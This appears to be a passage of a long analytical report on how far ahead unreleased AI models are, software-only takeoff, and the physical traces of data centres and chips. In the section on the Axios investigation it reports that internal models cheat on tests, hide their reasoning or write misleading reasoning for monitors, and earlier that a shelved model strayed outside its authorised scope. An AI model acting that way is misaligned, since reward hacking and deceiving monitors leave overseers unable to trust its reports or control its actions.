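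Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October 2026, the job of coordinating federal policy and the government's dealings with companies, consumers and religious organisations, according to his statement in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). It sounds closer to a national AGI project, partly because its head is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and its other leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reported that it will not operate as a research laboratory and has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. It will also review how the government learns about breaches, hacks and other AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The name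 is weak evidence of its purpose, because five days before the announcement Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", as STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) explained.

Neither initiative is a classified AGI project or evidence that one exists. The government could be running a small secret effort without any public sign of it, but the project described in *Situational Awareness* would be much harder to hide, because Congress would have to provide trillions of dollars and a few hundred prominent researchers would disappear from their companies. The period in which Aschenbrenner expects the project to start has only just begun, so his forecast hasn't failed. Putting the intelligence chief in charge of AI policy fits his view that the national security state is starting to take AI seriously, but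 so far it has produced only a task force and a deadline for a report.

There is less evidence about China. In January 2025, within days of OpenAI announcing its Stargate data centre project, China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure. Most reports valued this at $137 billion, but Harris and Harris put it at about $275 billion by adjusting for lower Chinese prices. Their figure makes sense for buildings and salaries but overstates how many imported chips the money can buy. They suggest that the investment could be the first decisive move towards a nationally coordinated superintelligence strategy. It could equally be an ordinary investment in infrastructure, as announced, since any large AI industry needs data centres.

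They also cite reports that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, made some employees hand in their passports because their work might involve state secrets. Local governments reportedly phoned headhunters to tell them to stop approaching its staff, and investors had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee. These reports suggest that Chinese authorities consider the company's knowledge worth guarding, as they might for any valuable industry. The reports don't show that Beijing has merged its AI companies or ordered them to build AGI, and claims about hidden Chinese computing sites need separate evidence. If Beijing did start such a project, it could hide it from its own public more easily than Washington could, because China has no opposition in the legislature and no free press.

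## How far unreleased models are ahead of public ones

AI companies leave a clearer record than governments do. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, about seven months later. ChatGPT, which astonished the public in between, ran on the older GPT-3.5. Anthropic also had a model in 2022 that it never released. It appears under the name "Unreleased 2022" in a study of the company by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

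A gap of seven months is within the three to nine months that AI Futures Project guessed in 2025. By early 2026, the gap for coding models may have shrunk to about a month. Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some of their best models for longer, and at least one of those models no longer had a release date.

### Models held back in 2026

In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations. The model's capability was not secret, because Anthropic published its score on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks and was developed by the research group Epoch AI. A straight line through the scores of Anthropic's best models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of the trend,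 according to Anthropic figures quoted in a comment on the post *Over eight months of progress in two*. Opus 4.7, a later public model, was only 1.0 point above the line, so the public was roughly four months of ordinary progress behind the customers who had Mythos.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A shelved model has no release date, so the public's delay in getting a comparable model keeps growing until the company releases one.

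METR's study, published on 5 November, gives the most precise dates. Its researchers worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and list three recent unreleased models under codenames. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. When the study came out, Model 2 had been finished for three to four months and Model 4 for about two months at most.

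A developer may need weeks after training to test a new model and make it useful, so these figures somewhat overstate how long Anthropic had been benefiting. But by October its staff were working with the strongest internal model. In informal Slack polls, they estimated that it made them about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Staff answered with little effort, and individual employees feeling twelve times as productive does not mean that the company as a whole speeds up that much.

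### The same delay can hide more

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. When models improve faster, a release delay of the same length hides more progress.

If progress is steady, the gap in capability is the pace multiplied by the delay. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 15 points a year, so a public model four months behind the internal frontier would be about 5 points behind (15 × 4/12). If the pace doubles to 30 points a year and the delay stays at four months, the gap grows to 10 points, which is eight months of progress at the earlier pace. Halving the delay to two months would then only bring the gap back to 5 points. For comparison, Mythos Preview stood out as a large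 jump at 5.8 points above Anthropic's trend.

Applying METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times to the same 15 points a year gives a gap of 6.5 to 15 points for a four-month delay. An outsider who knew the exact delay could therefore still be wrong about the gap by a factor of two.

Outsiders are also likely to notice a change of pace late, because they see only released models. The commenter who quoted Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.7 inferred from them that Mythos had probably not sped up the company's research by much, since the next public model was back on the old trend. This was reasonable given what was public at the time. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise writes that someone looking only at METR's data on public models could argue that progress jumped once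 with Mythos and otherwise carried on as before. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

The numbers are weaker evidence than he suggests. Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and adding newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. But the new estimate's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the earlier 1.7. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that growth before the speed-up may have been unusually slow.

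The delay may also get longer. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) points out that a public release takes a lot of work that does nothing for internal research. The company has to build filters against misuse, prepare the model for its cloud partners, deal with lawyers, and train the model for jobs such as designing slides. A company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first has less and less reason to do this work. Patel wants a rule requiring companies to release a model publicly before using it to build the next one. Close competitors would weaken the incentive to hold models back.

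### What the unreleased models have done in mathematics

Index points are a poor guide to what an unreleased model can do. The best public evidence comes from mathematics, where outsiders can check a result without access to the system that produced it.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. In September it had claimed that the same model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors. By late November, mathematicians thought the Navier–Stokes proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

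In August Anthropic said that an unreleased Claude had improved a long-standing result related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how prime numbers are distributed. It stressed then that it had not proved the hypothesis. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he said he had found with Claude. He had steered the work towards a promising approach, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

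Mathematicians accepted the proof as correct unusually quickly. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, and checking it meant confirming that each step follows and that the theorem in the code is the Riemann hypothesis. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that two organisations that support Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, certified both points a day after the release. They had run several independent checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Eisenstadt and Metz's *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also verified the proof on his own computer and had seen at least three other successful checks.

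International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields medallist James Maynard, who was "super excited" by the proof but noted that no human yet fully understands it. The certificate covers only the classical hypothesis, although Alpöge also claims a broader version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

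International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that Alpöge did not initially say which Claude he had used. Later reports describe an internal or "research" version. The proof is better evidence of what that version can do than of its lead over the public one. Measuring that lead would require giving a public Claude the same problem, the same amount of computing power and an equally skilled mathematician, and nobody has published such a test. Computing power could account for much of the difference. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely guesses that AI companies run their models with 10,000 times more compute than ordinary users do.

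OpenAI's results are more informative on this point because the company had been giving its models open problems for more than a year. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the groundbreaking results started when the company switched to a stronger model. He and his colleagues then saw questions they had thought about for years resolved one after another in a single Slack thread. This is the company's own account, and he doesn't report how often earlier models succeeded, but it suggests that the results came from the stronger model and not just from the effort spent on the problems.

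### What insiders told Axios

The broadest claims about the gap come from people who have worked with the models or know people who have. On 24 November the news site Axios published an investigation by Madison Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release*, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. The sources said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than anything they had released, after recent breakthroughs in reasoning that shocked the companies' own researchers. The models had not yet surpassed humans in virtually every field.

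According to the sources, the same advances had made the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, also teaches it to cheat when cheating scores higher. Researchers used to catch this by reading the reasoning a model wrote before answering, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. If that is right, even the developers may not know exactly how capable their models are.

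Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones. One idea, also described in Business Today's account of the investigation, was to sell limited access through products for businesses, science and mathematics. If a company chose purely internal use, the public frontier would stand still, and internal progress of 30 index points a year would widen the gap by the same amount.

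OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility begins in training. The spokesperson added that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the internal models are far ahead.

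The investigation contains no independent measurements. Mills gives no benchmark scores for the unreleased models and no estimate of the gap in months, and the sources are anonymous. There are more than two dozen of them, which makes invention unlikely, but they could all be exaggerating in the same direction. Employees who want their company to slow down have reason to stress how powerful its models are. So do employees who own shares in it, and Anthropic had gone public only the week before.

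### OpenAI's pretraining numbers

Pachocki's essay, published on 22 November, contains a series of numbers from inside a company, which the Axios sources did not provide. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in a set of documents held back from training, the model assigns a probability p to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over all of these tokens, so a lower number means better prediction.

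On OpenAI's main test set, its own internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. The model that began producing the mathematical breakthroughs scored about 0.76. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, they correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of about 50%, but says he doesn't know what they will be.

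He considers the measure important because these small differences in prediction go with very large differences in ability. But he acknowledges that nobody could have told in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and this limits what outsiders can learn from a score. A competitor who reads that OpenAI has reached 0.76 learns that its model predicts code unusually well, but needs other evidence to know that it can also do research mathematics.

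The accompanying chart of OpenAI's models shows steep improvement in 2026. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as showing a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. Pachocki attributes the steepness mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

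Microsoft then supplied a rare comparison between companies. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base on the same data and got 0.819, which its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, described as roughly similar to the result for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026. The difference between 0.819 and 0.76 is about 0.06, or roughly three quarters of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This gives some idea of how far OpenAI's pretraining advanced within a few months, but it doesn't measure the gap in November, because by then OpenAI had both released and trained stronger models.

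A company could build a large lead in the later stages of training without improving its perplexity. According to Mowshowitz, pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, even though the models became much more capable. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages, especially from teaching models to reason before they answer. Scores from different companies are also hard to compare unless, like Microsoft, they use the same data and divide text into tokens in the same way. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

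Anthropic had not published equivalent figures. Mowshowitz suggests that American securities law may be one reason, since the company's quiet period after its stock market listing lasted until 14 December.

### Who knows how large the gap is?

METR has seen more than anyone else outside Anthropic. The company gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and about fifteen interviews with key staff. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement carried by ETV Bharat. He accepted that the cuts made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show others how to go faster. Anthropic therefore disclosed that the models existed and roughly how fast they were improving,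 but not the methods behind them.

Even METR had to rely largely on scores that Anthropic supplied. OpenAI likewise made its own perplexity measurements. There seems to be no published test in which outsiders ran a company's best internal model and its best public one on the same tasks, so outsiders must still largely trust the companies about the size of the gap.

Outsiders learned of the gap much faster. They found out about Anthropic's Models 2, 3 and 4 within about four months of the end of training, and about the Riemann proof five days after Alpöge says he found it. But both companies wanted credit for their mathematics, and Anthropic had invited METR in, so these cases are weak evidence of how long a company could hide a model if it tried. A successfully concealed model would also be missing from this series.

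Neither company has published results that would reveal whether it is ahead of the other. The 2026 cases do show that a developer can have a model good enough to help settle a 167-year-old problem while its customers use a weaker one. Whether the developer can turn that into a lasting lead over its rivals depends on how much the model speeds up work on its successor.

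## Whether a lead can grow without new hardware

A developer that needs a new data centre for every big advance will struggle to hide its progress, because outsiders can see the construction. They can also estimate the size of its chip stock, which its lead will roughly follow. But if a developer can get far ahead by improving software on the chips it already owns, for example with a better training algorithm, its lead could become enormous while its chip orders and power use stay about the same.

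Forecasters use the term "software-only takeoff" for rapid, self-reinforcing progress on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the neural network's design, the training methods, the data and the tools that let a model act.

A company can also change what its existing chips do. In July 2026 OpenAI itself disclosed, in a product announcement, that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). That shift required no new construction.

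### How improvements can feed on themselves

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the standard argument for a software-only takeoff in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI. They ask what would happen if an AI could do every task in AI research but the hardware stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, so more research would get done. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

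In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still if the pattern continues.

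Eth and Davidson summarise this with a number, r, which is how many times the software doubles each time the cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative effort means all the research work done so far. To double the software once, that total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers are now available to do it, which gives

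time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

At r = 1, each doubling takes exactly as long as the last, so progress continues at a steady pace. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes about 0.89 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each takes about 1.35 times as long, so progress slows.

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. With r = 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes 32 times better in about ten months. With r = 1.2, the same five doublings take about four months, and the formula gives infinitely good software about nine months from the start. That is impossible, so r has to fall at some point as the software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

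A covert lead can grow a great deal even if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software ordinarily doubles in efficiency about every six months. Rivals at that pace would improve about threefold in the ten months the holder needs for its 32-fold improvement, so the holder's software would pull ahead by a factor of about ten even as its progress slowed. This gain comes from the initial jump in speed, when a huge AI workforce takes over from a few thousand people. Progress accelerates after that jump only if r is above 1.

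### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson start from Epoch AI's estimates of r. The median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and central estimates in other fields ran from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise their own range to about 1 to 4, because these figures leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run. They then make a judgement call and cut it to about 0.5 to 2, because all the historical progress happened while researchers' computing power was growing. The final range spans 1, and they conclude that a software-only takeoff is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't intervene.

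More recently, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cited central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% intervals for two of the three areas include values below 1. If r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation.

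That estimate is less independent than its long author list suggests, because Eth and Davidson are on it. It also assumes that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by about 2.6. Output would normally be expected to rise by less than double, since some researchers will duplicate each other's work, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, treats diminishing returns to parallel labour as a separate parameter. If output only doubles and r stays the same, the tenfold rise takes nearly two years.

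However, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any initial jump. Chan and colleagues think this jump could be large. They estimate that OpenAI already has enough chips to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if an expert-level AI needs about as much computation to run as today's models. But it might need far more. Eth and Davidson point out that if the first such systems need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

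### Do experiments need more chips?

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, and each test uses chips. A million AI systems doing research on the chips that a thousand people used before might spend most of their time waiting for results. This is the main objection to a software-only takeoff.

Economists describe such limits with a production function with constant elasticity of substitution. Let K be the compute available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, both measured relative to today. With equal weight on each, the speed of research is

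(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The exponent ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. When it is negative, research needs both. If chips (K) stay at 1 and research labour (L) grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and the speed approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ). With ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so unlimited research labour only doubles the pace. With ρ = −0.4 the ceiling is about 5.7, and at ρ = 0 there is none.

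| Research labour | Speed if ρ = −1 | Speed if ρ = −0.4 | Speed if ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 5.7 | Unlimited |

When the ceiling is low, most of the gain comes from the first increases in labour. With ρ = −1, ten times the labour gets a company to 1.8 times its starting level, and the next few million AI researchers add almost nothing.

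Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which case is closest to reality. Using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, they looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed with wages and the price of compute. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). There is a ceiling if σ is below 1, but not if it is above 1, because labour can then stand in for compute.

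The two models produced opposite results. In the basic model, σ was 2.58, so a software-only takeoff looked possible. In the second, where progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the best current model, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

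The answers differ because the two models treat different things as the input that researchers need. In one model, the input is compute, which became much cheaper relative to wages over the period. Companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which looks like substitution toward the cheaper input. In the other, the input is experiments at the scale of the largest models. Those models grew so quickly that one such experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. If companies need these experiments, they were spending a growing share on something whose price was rising, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

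The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company and year. To estimate research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which final training runs used 10% of its research and development compute and experiments the other 90%. The two sources may define research differently, but the ratio of research to training compute is about 27 times higher in the second. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their own second estimate in particular could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

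Much therefore depends on how small a useful experiment can be. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. They also expect automated researchers to catch bugs before running an experiment and to stop it as soon as they have learned enough. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If people could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

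In reply to the last point, Whitfill and Wu argue that better algorithms make experiments and the main training run more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-sized experiments a company can run stays the same. The value of some ideas is also clear only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which brings large gains at high training compute but relatively small ones at low compute. A lab that tested everything on small models might have overlooked it.

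Training time is a bottleneck as well as chips. A training run can take three months or more, however many AI researchers a company has. Eth and Davidson think a company could shorten its runs by using part of each efficiency gain to save time. A 30-fold gain, for example, could cut the next run to a third of its length and still leave a tenfold gain for a stronger model. Companies can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

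Tasks that only humans can do are another limit. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go only ten times faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore distinguishes efficiency gains, which supply more research labour from the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that need a human. A company that made its models more efficient but no more capable could still be limited by how fast its staff did the remaining tasks.

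### What different speeds do to a lead

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has a research multiplier of 25 in August 2027, and its Chinese rival DeepCent has one of 10. DeepCent is two months behind, which at OpenBrain's current pace amounts to 50 months of algorithmic progress at human speed.

OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so its two-month lead represents between 20 and 50 months of human-speed progress, or about 35 if the multiplier rose steadily. After that, OpenBrain makes 25 months of progress each calendar month and DeepCent makes 10, so the gap widens by 15 months every month. If neither multiplier changed, a gap of 35 months would grow to 65 by October, and DeepCent would need another six and a half months to reach OpenBrain's October position.

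The multipliers of 25 and 10 apply only to progress in algorithms. In the scenario, about half of ordinary AI progress comes from extra computing power, which AI research does not speed up. The multipliers for overall progress are therefore about 13 and 5.5.

A multiplier of 25 is also far above both ceilings calculated earlier, 2 and 5.7. To reach it on fixed chips, with equal weights, ρ would have to be closer to zero than about −0.22. *AI 2027* does account for the bottleneck. In March, its 200,000 copies of Agent-3 are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet research goes only four times faster. But it assumes a much looser limit than either ceiling.

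If the ceiling were 2, OpenBrain would reach it early and DeepCent some months later. Both would then move at double speed, and the lead would stop growing unless one of them had more chips. Chips matter in the story even without such a low ceiling, since OpenBrain's larger stock is the main reason it moves faster. A software-only takeoff would thus favour whoever had the most chips when it began. Rivals could see that advantage beforehand, but not what the holder was achieving with the chips.

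### Is AI speeding up AI research already?

Companies have handed a lot of work to AI. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also tracks how much of its research and development AI completes with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, according to Chan and colleagues.

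This doesn't mean research went 26% faster, let alone several times faster. If AI did a quarter of the existing work instantly and people did the rest as before, the work would take three quarters as long, making it about 1.3 times as fast. The gain could be larger if AI also did useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for, or smaller if people spent the saved time checking the results.

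Direct estimates of productivity are higher but unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues list a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a figure of roughly 4 times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. The trend is clearly upward, but METR's later finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the company's staff and computing power were also growing.

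Cunningham and colleagues turn this evidence into a test of whether the feedback loop could sustain itself with no growth in staff or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past data suggest that making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score by one point. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been roughly tripling each year, so 15% more research effort eventually produces 15% more efficiency. For the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain must therefore make research at least 15% more productive.

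Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9% since the arrival of coding agents. At that figure, a one-point gain from new chips would lead to another 0.6 points, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points. AI therefore already increases what a company gets from new hardware, but progress would slow if the company stopped adding hardware and staff.

The estimated 9% may not be as far below the 15% threshold as it appears. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which is an estimate for pretraining alone. Another estimate in their review, covering every stage of training, is tenfold. If that is right and everything else stays the same, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop is already strong enough. The 100-fold growth in OpenAI's use of coding models could instead raise the threshold, to about 19% if it meant that research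 effort was quadrupling each year while efficiency still tripled. The 9% could also be too high or too low, because it comes from reported gains in engineers' productivity.

Cunningham and colleagues also say that the 9% has been rising and that a self-sustaining acceleration could begin soon. Chan and colleagues agree that the industry has not reached the threshold and think newer systems are probably getting close. Their reading is reasonable, but it relies on the same calculation, so it adds little independent support.

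An acceleration could also begin and then stall. If running a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that process's compute use would cut the total only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts, and expect them because AI will be better at some parts of the work than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, research can at most double its efficiency. A growth spurt could still give a company a lead of several months, but rivals could catch up once it ended.

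### Customers, data and tests outside the lab

A takeoff that used no new chips would still be hard to hide if it depended on people outside the company. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain pays billions of dollars for human workers to record themselves doing long tasks, so that Agent-2 can learn from them. It would be hard to advertise jobs on that scale and keep their purpose secret. AI Futures Project similarly had doubts about concealment because AGI might need to learn from millions of customer interactions.

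Recent progress has made a data shortage less likely to hold back some kinds of work. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. But in mathematics and coding, models increasingly learn from their own attempts, with a computer checking whether each answer is right. This method suits AI research unusually well, because an AI can change a training program, run it and measure whether the new version is better, all inside one data centre. Skill at AI research, which matters most for a software-only takeoff, is therefore among the easiest abilities to improve without outsiders.

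A lead that grows through better algorithms alone may not transfer to much else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad ones, which affect the wider economy. They show that algorithms could improve at an accelerating rate while broad capabilities did not, perhaps because suitable data were lacking. A narrow acceleration would be easy to hide because hardly anything outside the lab would change. It would also be worth less to the holder, because a system that excelled at AI research might still be mediocre at running a factory or planning a military campaign.

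Customers also test products in ways a company may not think of. Good benchmark results don't always lead to real gains in productivity, and a company that used its models only internally would learn about their failures mainly from its own staff. Their feedback is probably enough for programming and AI research, since they do both regularly. A model meant for hospitals or supply chains would need users who work there.

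Customers also supply money, which Cunningham and colleagues include as a separate feedback loop, in which better AI brings in revenue that pays for more chips and data. A holder that keeps its best model to itself weakens this loop. But the loop is slow, and it depends partly on chip purchases that outsiders could notice. A company attempting a takeoff on the chips it already has needs only enough income to run them and pay its staff for some months, which investors or sales of weaker models might cover.

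Physical experiments are harder to keep in-house. In biology, feedback may be slow, noisy or expensive, and even an AI better than any human scientist might have to wait for cells to grow. New materials may require new supply chains. A hidden system could design a drug or a machine on the company's servers, but the company would need laboratories, suppliers and eventually test subjects to find out whether the design worked.

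## What data centres, chips and power use give away

Even a lead that grows through software alone begins with a large stock of chips. The company or state has to buy, house, power and cool them, which leaves traces that outsiders can find. These traces are good evidence of how much computing it could do, but not of what it is using the chips for.

### The traces of a new site

The earliest public trace of a data centre is often an announcement by the company, which wants investors and customers to know about the site. But a company that wants to hide a site can choose not to announce it, and announcements can be misleading. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), compared satellite images with official claims about a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, and found inconsistencies.

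A covert project would find permits hard to avoid. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group tracks these sites, the application lists the generators and their power, and sometimes includes blueprints and the owner's name. Many local governments put these files online, so a journalist or a rival can read about a site before it is built. These practices vary between American localities and even more between countries.

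An electricity company must know about a large new customer well before it supplies the power, and some of this information becomes public. In 2024, the American grid operator MISO reported a list of new loads, many of them large data centres. A developer can generate its own power instead, but outsiders can still find the equipment. Epoch AI found the gas turbines that xAI installed for its Colossus 2 site in Memphis. xAI had put them across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval faster, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported.

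Satellites can detect a site once builders clear the land. Images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellite are free, frequent and sharp enough to show cleared ground and new buildings. Sharper commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, which newspapers can afford as well as intelligence services. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the time from construction to operation as just over one year to about 3.6 years. Outsiders watching the right place therefore get at least a year's warning before a large new site starts operating.

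Chip purchases give less warning, because a chip goes into service only about three months after its sale, by Epoch AI's assumption. But they are hard to hide from the industry. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced AI chips, and three firms make the special memory they need. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their performance. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them.

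Buyers can still get chips secretly. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, so if the median is right, more than half of the smuggled chips have not been publicly documented.

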